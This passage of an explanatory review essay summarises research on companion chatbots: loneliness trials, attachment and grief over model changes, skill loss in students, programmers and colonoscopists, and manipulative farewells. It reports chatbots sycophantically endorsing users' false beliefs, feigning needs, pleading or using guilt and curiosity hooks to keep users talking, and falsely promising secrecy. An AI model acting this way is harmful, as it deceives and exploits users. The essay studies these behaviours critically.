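More surprisingly, people who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with people in the trial of single conversations, those who discussed emotions were no worse off, while those who debated policy were better off by 0.16 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and it would be surprising if debating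 policy were the best way for a chatbot to improve someone's mood.

These results compare one chatbot with another, so they do not show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. They also do not show whether warmth helps very lonely people, who were a minority in a sample of the general public. The trial was milder than ordinary use of a companion chatbot, which is available at any hour and may plead with a user who tries to leave. Kirk and colleagues note that lawsuits over the deaths of young users suggest more direct harm among vulnerable people than their trial could detect.

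The effect on beliefs was larger. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people rated AI systems in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain. Most people remained sceptical. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

One trial bears on the dispute about whether machines that seem to care deceive people. All participants talked to the same underlying model, but its warmth was set at random. Those given warm settings came away more inclined to believe in machine consciousness, although they had learned nothing more about it than the others. Relationship-seeking behaviour can therefore shift what people believe about machines without giving them better reasons, even when they know they are talking to software. This shift cannot explain all of the attachment,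 because the change in belief about real consciousness was smaller than the change in how friendly the chatbot seemed.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days and sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

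The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to use it, and the lonelier ones may have chosen to talk for longer. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start only partly solves this, because events during the month can affect both loneliness and use. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He gets lonelier and spends his newly free evenings with ChatGPT. His records would show heavy use followed by loneliness, even though the breakup caused both.

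The trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, which makes that comparison look safer, but the early account adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot, and this undoes some of the protection that random assignment gives. After the adjustment, voice seemed to do people more good than text. Talking aloud takes longer than reading, so someone of average loneliness might spend 15 minutes a day on voice, while only an unusually lonely person would spend 15 minutes typing. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore compares an ordinary voice user with a lonely text user, and voice looks beneficial even if it has no effect. The adjusted figures could still be right, but relying on them requires assuming that nothing else about people affects both their minutes and their loneliness.

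The revised version, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), drops the claim and reports no significant effects of the conditions people were assigned to. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects against loneliness, or that personal conversations increase it, is relying on findings the researchers have replaced.

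ChatGPT may still have affected some participants' loneliness. Every participant used it, so the trial could only detect differences between ways of using it. If all of them had made people slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, equally, the comparison would have come out the same. Measuring the change from the first day to the last does not isolate ChatGPT's effect either, because loneliness can change over a month with the weather, the holidays or the experience of answering questions about it. A group that went without a chatbot for the 28 days would have helped separate ChatGPT's effect from these other influences.

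### What OpenAI's records add

OpenAI published a companion analysis of ordinary use, Phang, Lampe and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). It covers more than three million conversations, mostly in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. To protect privacy, no person read them; a language model checked each one for signs of emotional involvement, such as loneliness, pet names or a user seeking support.

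The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Most conversations were neutral or about a task. Signs of emotional involvement were more common among power users, which fits the trial's finding that heavy use went with more signs of dependence. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the signs of emotional involvement, so an average over all users could hide a serious problem in a few of them.

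In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in speech as in text. In the trial, however, people assigned to voice did not end up significantly different from people assigned to text. This suggests that people who want an emotional conversation may choose to have it aloud, rather than being drawn into an emotional bond by the voice. The two results don't conflict, as an affectionate chat need not make anyone dependent.

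Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey that popped up on ChatGPT's website. Power users were slightly more likely than users in the random sample to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. The random sample reported slightly more casual conversation with it. Heavy use need not be emotional, since a person can talk to ChatGPT for hours a day to practise Spanish. Replies were voluntary and the survey appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed some of the people of most interest.

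### Evidence that chatbots ease loneliness

Several experiments have found that talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely. Tappin's 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* describes a series of them published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one, people spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 each day for a week were less lonely on most days than those who did not. A third found that GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

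*CoMPASS* (2026) presents a test of how chatbots respond to users who grow attached to them. It cites two studies, one from 2026, in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a similar benefit from Replika, which is sold as a companion.

These findings are compatible with those of Kirk's team, who also saw people's mood lift after a conversation. A fifteen-minute conversation can ease someone's loneliness that evening without leaving them less lonely a month later. Tappin, who uses the experiments to make a point about method, calls the research "distinctly imperfect" because of its design and analysis. The week-long experiment is the most useful because the benefit lasted beyond a single sitting, but a week is shorter than the period in which Kirk and colleagues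 saw enthusiasm fade.

Studies that follow people for longer are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Greater use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and the proposed explanation is that heavier use went with less contact with other people. A year is long enough for chatbot use to displace human contact, and two surveys give better evidence of this than one. But depression could also produce this pattern by leading people to withdraw from friends, turn to a chatbot and feel worse. Almost two-thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions about why.

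In the same survey, 108 of the 439 active companion users who returned, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots entirely within about a year. This is hopeful, though the figure does not measure how hard they found it to stop.

A person can also be both comforted by a chatbot and dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues that sorted users of companion chatbots into types. One type, the "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness and more problematic use. A survey would need to measure both to describe this group accurately. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied chat histories that users donated to them, found a less satisfied user who told a chatbot they were sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

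### Compared with what

Tappin argues that the result of every study of chatbots' effects depends on what people would otherwise have been doing. The same chatbot can look helpful compared with an hour of brooding, no better than a chat with a stranger, and possibly harmful compared with dinner with a friend. None of the loneliness experiments he describes compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family, which is the time people fear chatbots will displace.

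He makes a similar point about the experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, in which agreeable chatbots left people less willing to apologise. The human advisers in that research were strangers, and the comparison chatbot had instructions to disapprove. Few people take a family quarrel to a stranger or to someone set on disapproving. The woman with the sister might have phoned her best friend, who could have taken her side even more warmly than the chatbot did. If so, the chatbot's flattery would still be inaccurate, but its effect on her would be smaller than the experiments suggest. But a friend may also know the sister, and would eventually tire of the subject.

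The problem is just as serious for evidence of benefit. Tappin discusses Therabot, a chatbot that experts built to treat mental illness. Over four weeks, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more in people who used it than in people on a waiting list. Some research suggests that being on a waiting list makes people worse, because they know help exists but are not getting it. This may explain part of Therabot's apparent success. Still, the waiting list is the right comparison for people who are on one.

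A comparison can also make a result less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. Without the word-game group, continued use of the companion might have looked like the start of an addiction. The increased sadness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues calls for the same caution, since people might also be sad to lose a daily crossword. However, that would not explain why the warm chatbots produced more sadness than the cold ones.

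Researchers need to know what chatbots are replacing to choose the right comparison, but they know little about it. Tappin suggests time-use diaries and experiments in which some people give up chatbots for a while, as researchers have done with social media. Lonely people need particular attention because they are the most likely both to benefit from a companion chatbot and to turn to one. In a survey of students who used companion chatbots, also described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 90% were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. Some of these lonely users may have had no human company for a chatbot to replace.

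The answer could also change as more people use chatbots. Tappin imagines someone who would once have called a friend, but whose friend is now busy with a chatbot too. A trial that assigns one person at a time to give up chatbots would miss this effect, because everyone else would still be using theirs.

### When the companion changes

Companies can change or withdraw a chatbot overnight, and users' reactions have several times shown how attached some of them were. In February 2023, the maker of Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. *Vice* reported that users were in crisis and that many felt their companion had suddenly rejected them. Later that year, the companion app Soulmate shut down, and *Business Insider* described people grieving the "death" of their AI lovers.

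Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, examined accounts of emotional dependence on Replika and harm to users' mental health. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, the study found that people who thought of the program as intimate, understanding and always available felt intense loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended the relationship.

Laestadius also found that some users came to believe that Replika needed them. Users who log in for that reason are acting on a false belief, and they cannot use Replika less without feeling that they are letting someone down. Deception and dependency therefore reinforce each other. Laestadius stresses that companion chatbots do not harm everyone who uses them, and attributes the harm to a combination of users' circumstances and Replika's design.

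The same thing happened with a general chatbot. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or partner, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again. *CoMPASS* cites an analysis of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that documented grief over model changes among people who considered a chatbot their companion.

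Posts on such forums come from the most attached users and the most upset ones, so they cannot show how many people grieved. OpenAI's November 2024 survey suggests milder reactions among other users. Both ordinary and heavy users said a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality would affect them, and heavy users expected only slightly more distress than ordinary users.

Such grief is a sign of attachment, but not necessarily of unhealthy dependency. A widower who talked to Replika every night and also kept up with his friends might be heartbroken by an update even if nothing had been wrong with him before it. In his case, the company caused the distress by taking away something harmless, and warning him or letting him keep the old version would have spared him some of it.

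For someone who had dropped her friends, keeping the old version would have prolonged the problem. OpenAI had to reduce GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, so some people who wanted the model back may have missed the behaviour that made it a poor adviser. Both kinds of user would have asked for the same thing, so OpenAI could not tell them apart by their protests.

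## Loss of skill and independent judgement

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister wants to send her a message. If she writes it herself and has the chatbot correct the spelling, she delegates a task. If the chatbot writes every difficult message for her, after a year she may lose some of her skill at saying hard things kindly, for lack of practice. If she asks the chatbot whether she owes her sister an apology and does what it says, she delegates a judgement about what to value or do.

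### When handing something over is harmless

Handing over a task is harmless when a person wants the result rather than the practice, and mistakes are minor or easy to spot. Spelling in a text message meets both conditions. Homework usually doesn't, because teachers set it to make students practise.

People can also lose many skills without suffering for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. It also matters whether the substitute will be available when they need it. Whether they ever had the skill matters too, because a trainee who never learned it may not know what she is missing, while a doctor who is out of practice can practise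 again.

Deferring to someone else's judgement is often sensible too. Sharma's team points out that a doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about her own health. Whether this harms her depends on whether the doctor acts in what she considers her best interest, which medical training and ethics exist partly to ensure. Letting a friend choose a film is harmless because little depends on the choice, but a woman takes a greater risk if she lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband. The right answer depends on what she wants from a marriage, and the chatbot can draw only on what she has typed.

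### Practising with the answers at hand

The best-known classroom evidence comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, with a version designed to guide them through the steps, or with no chatbot.

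During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without one, and students with the guided version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without chatbots, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, equivalent to about 50 marks instead of 60. Students who had used the guided version did about as well as those who had never had a chatbot, so the safeguards largely prevented the harm, but their higher practice scores did not lead to better exam results.

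Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch", getting through the problems without learning how to solve them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*, students who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

Help from a language model can also teach people. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, scores rose by 17% among learners who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% among those who received none. The learners were given worked solutions to study and could not ask a chatbot to do the next problem for them. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells such tools, likewise links the harm to general-purpose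 chatbots that let students skip the effort needed to acquire a skill.

Newer classroom research supports the same conclusion, but less securely. FutureEd reports that one of the researchers behind *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, worries that "cognitive surrender" extends beyond word problems to writing and science. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and FutureEd cautions that it does not settle how much AI harms learning.

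### Programmers who skip the errors

Adults learning at work have the same choice between finishing a job and understanding it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, with instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

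The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. It did help people finish the second task. Everyone with AI completed it, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

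The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think working through those errors taught people how the library behaves. They had not planned the comparison of question types, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

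They also watched recordings of the screens and sorted programmers by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
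| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These results are only weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway.

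More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, according to the paper's figures, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes them as mostly junior engineers. The result therefore does not apply only to beginners. These programmers failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had, and they were working for about an hour, for a flat fee, with instructions to go as fast as they could. Someone who needed Trio for a job might go back and learn it properly, and the programmers who did well on the quiz might have forgotten it all a month later.

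In two early trials for the study, 35% and then about 25% of people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. They may have just wanted to finish quickly and get paid, but workers with deadlines have much the same motive.

### Doctors when the AI is switched off

Professionals could lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Newer systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who get used to the marks might search less carefully without them.

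Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out these 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

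The patients before and after were different people, and they were not randomly assigned. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences remain, and notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any extra growths the doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous.

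According to The Hospitalist, the fall was steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of its equipment.

Romańczyk told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the system marked polyps for them, which gives his explanation some support. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

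A larger and longer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

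| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. Pedersen's team suggests that the Polish doctors were affected because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the system. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have paid little attention to the system, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and so had little chance to become reliant on it.

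The trial was not randomised either, because everyone went through the phases in the same order. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss of skill. The results for experienced doctors do not rule out a loss, because the margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team discusses, also found no decline in examinations without AI, but growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

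### Does the loss last?

No study described here demonstrates a lasting loss of skill. The experiments on students and programmers were randomised, but they measured soon after practice how much people had learned. The colonoscopy studies covered existing skills over months or years, but without random assignment. Only the Norwegian trial had a planned phase in which the same people worked after AI was permanently removed.

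*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies' existing usage records would be a poor way to find out whether AI is eroding learning at scale. The records cover enormous numbers of people, but they mostly show how people use abilities they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people form a skill, but they are small. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

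Surveys can reach more people, but they depend on what people notice about themselves. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported reading documentation less often when they used AI, and learning fewer programming languages or learning them less thoroughly. They also seem to be getting better at designing software and directing AI. Whether this is a loss depends on whether they can still tell when the AI is wrong.

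### Letting a chatbot decide

Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, looked for people handing over their judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for three kinds of potential distortion:

- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example when the chatbot confirms that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
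- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the chatbot make choices that should express her own values, or carry them out, for example by dictating messages to someone she is dating.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A smaller version of Claude removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger version rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreement when the human chose "severe".

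Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The false beliefs usually began with the user, and the chatbot sycophantically endorsed them. Users also asked it for verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and rarely disputed the answers.

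In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when the text suggested that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs, often a statement of regret, that the user had acted against their own values. Users can't complain about a false belief while they still hold it, as they can about a message they regret sending.

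These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma's team also used 360 artificial prompts to test a scoring model of the kind used in preference training. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common distorting replies were. The model's scores therefore did not reflect the users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did not correct for it either.

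It is much harder to find out what happened after a conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, the team found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that the user had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". But a woman who sends her sister a scripted message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot whether it ended the relationship or her sister forgave her. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not connect what a user asked with what she did days later.

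The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because most harm would go unreported. This is reasonable only if their system rarely flags harmless conversations, and it made some mistakes. For example, its search for users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who wanted Claude to call *them* master. As with OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment, such errors could account for much of the total.

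### The calculator argument

People have long handed over skills to machines and usually gained by it. The blog Live in the Future describes the effect of calculators on students as a mild version of what chatbots now do. Few adults regret being slow at long division. Shen and Tamkin give the similar example of accounting software, which took over raw calculations and freed professionals to look for better tax strategies. On this view, today's students and programmers will not miss the skills they are giving up.

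But a calculator is almost never wrong if the user presses the right keys, and someone with a rough sense of numbers will notice if she hasn't. Chatbots make more mistakes and write them as fluently as correct answers. The user therefore has to catch the errors, and this often takes the very skill she has handed over. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that she catches, the share of wrong answers that get through is

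$$e(1 - c)$$

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how losing a skill can lead to unhealthy dependency. A bookkeeper gets 5% of entries wrong when she works alone. She starts using a system that gets 9% wrong, but she catches two-thirds of its errors, so only 3% of entries end up wrong. After some years out of practice she catches none, and 9% end up wrong. By then she might get 15% wrong if she worked alone. She is worse off than before she had the system, but giving it up would make her results worse still, at least until she relearned the work.

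The calculator argument can still hold when users are unable to check the tool, if the tool is accurate enough. With an error rate of 2%, the bookkeeper would be better off than she was at the start even if she caught no errors. The argument can also hold if somebody else does the checking, as when a pharmacist catches a doctor's mistake. It cannot justify a fallible tool when its users can no longer spot its errors and nobody else can spot them either. Shen and Tamkin note that people remain responsible for the final product, yet the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to check it.

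Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If those gains hold up in ordinary practice, a patient whose doctor always has the system may benefit even if the doctor gets worse at finding adenomas without it. That loss of skill would harm patients examined when the system is switched off or broken. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with the system, so they had no gain to offset the risk of losing skill.

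Better models weaken the objection because they make fewer errors for users to catch. The students used a chatbot based on GPT-4 and the programmers used one based on GPT-4o, and companies have since released better models. But newer coding tools also do more of the work on their own, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from them. Interfaces that make users think before they see an answer might help preserve the skill.

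Greater accuracy is a weaker reason for handing over judgement than for handing over arithmetic. Anyone can check the answer to a long division, but whether the woman owes her sister an apology depends partly on how much she values the relationship compared with being right. A better model might predict more accurately how her sister would take an apology, but it could not settle how much that should matter to her. She could still ask it what her sister might say and then make up her own mind. None of the studies above tested whether people who let a chatbot make such decisions for a year get worse at making them.

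## Manipulation by systems built to hold attention

At eleven at night the woman types that she is going to bed. The chatbot's next message could keep her talking in several ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives her a reason she can weigh | "You wanted to finish the message to your sister tonight. It needs about ten more minutes." |
| Deception | Causes a false belief | "I won't remember any of this tomorrow" (from a chatbot that saves notes) |
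| Coercion | Threatens her with a loss | "If you leave now, I'll delete everything you've told me." |
| Manipulation | Exploits a weakness or bypasses her judgement | "There's one line in your sister's text that I haven't mentioned yet." |

Manipulation need not involve anything false. There may be such a line, but the message works because people find it hard to ignore a hint. If the line mattered, the chatbot could have told her what it was. The boundary between manipulation and persuasion is not sharp. A reminder about the unfinished message is ordinary persuasion, but it comes closer to manipulation if the system has learned that she gives in when she is tired.

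A chatbot can also manipulate a user by feigning feelings. "Please don't leave, I need you!" expresses a need that the chatbot presumably lacks. If the user believes it, the deception makes it harder for them to cut down on using the chatbot, as with the Replika users in Laestadius's study who thought the program needed them.

The plea may work even if she believes none of it, because ignoring a plea feels rude. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, likewise argues that such designs can influence people who know they are talking to software.

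In design, a dark pattern is a feature that steers users into acting against their own interests. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) adopts an established definition that requires the feature to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the designer intended it to. A chatbot's message can therefore be called manipulative without establishing what anyone at the company intended.

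### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues studied what companion chatbots write when a user tries to leave. In a preliminary study for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they found that nearly a quarter of users on three apps said goodbye before leaving, and that goodbyes were more common after long conversations. The rest left without giving the chatbot a farewell to answer.

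The team then tested six popular apps. Simulated users exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and wellness, and none of its replies were manipulative. Including it lowers the overall share to 31%. The paper's closing discussion describes the share as "nearly half", but the counts do not support that.

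These figures are averages across apps, so they do not show how often a typical user gets such a reply. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, some of whom may have been designed to be jealous or possessive, and users who chose them might enjoy the drama. But the pleading replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

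To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives part of each reply, the share of the apps' manipulative replies that used the tactic, and what participants did next. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

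| Tactic | From the reply | Share of manipulative replies | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
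| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

Joshi and colleagues report that 21% of the apps' responses implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, but that figure is the share of manipulative replies only. Among all replies from the five apps, the share was about 8%.

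The best-known result is that manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages people sent when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. It is so large partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral farewell. People sent three or four messages where they would usually have sent none, and stayed for under two minutes. The hint also practically requires a reply, since people have to ask to find out what the chatbot was going to say.

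### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained the farewell had made them feel, and the researchers tested whether these feelings could statistically explain the extra activity. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they replied angrily and then left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

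This analysis depends on people's memories of their feelings, and it left out politeness. De Freitas's team also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote something after the manipulative farewell. In these, 43% of people replied politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% pushed back, with remarks such as "Are you threatening me?" Three-quarters said again that they were leaving. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Politeness was more common than curiosity or anger, so those two emotions are probably only part of the explanation.

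Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after five or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well at both lengths, raising curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale without changing expected enjoyment. People evidently do not have to be attached to a chatbot for this tactic to work. The experiment cannot show whether pleading and guilt work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

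Companies could lose customers by using the cruder tactics. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell from an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the attempt at restraint. The hint, which had kept people longest, averaged 43. That was not measurably different from the neutral farewell, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative.

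Noticing manipulation seems to help people resist it, but not reliably. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), summarising a later version of the research, reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), which develops tools to protect users from such designs, cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them.

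The participants were paid volunteers in single sessions, and two extra minutes with a chatbot do little harm. Any harm would come from repetition and affect users who already find it hard to leave, such as teenagers or lonely people. De Freitas and colleagues leave the effects of repetition and the effects on these users to future research.

### Thirty-seven dark patterns

A chatbot could also manipulate someone at points other than goodbyes. Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns that researchers had already described in websites, games and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They arrived at 37 patterns in five groups.

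| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promised a tester that her secret was safe with it, although company staff may read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | Replika advertises a companion "that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | ChatGPT ends an answer by hinting at something else it could reveal |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion app called Cute AI begs the user not to "leave cruelly" |
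| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" and suggested upgrading when the user could not open them |

The taxonomy describes possible dark patterns but does not measure how common they are. Joshi and colleagues include advertisements timed for moments when a user is vulnerable and chatbots that demand payment to keep a user's shared history, but they found no evidence of either. Some of their examples are also quite innocent. They classify it as a dark pattern when ChatGPT and Claude ask for room dimensions after a question about furniture. A chatbot needs those measurements to tell a user whether a sofa will fit, and Joshi and colleagues accept that the questions may be helpful.

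The taxonomy also includes errors such as invented facts, which do not obviously benefit the company and so do not meet the definition in *Playing Games with My Heart*. A broad list helps designers check a product for problems, but it is less useful for deciding whether a company has done something wrong, because that depends on whether the feature serves the company at the user's expense.

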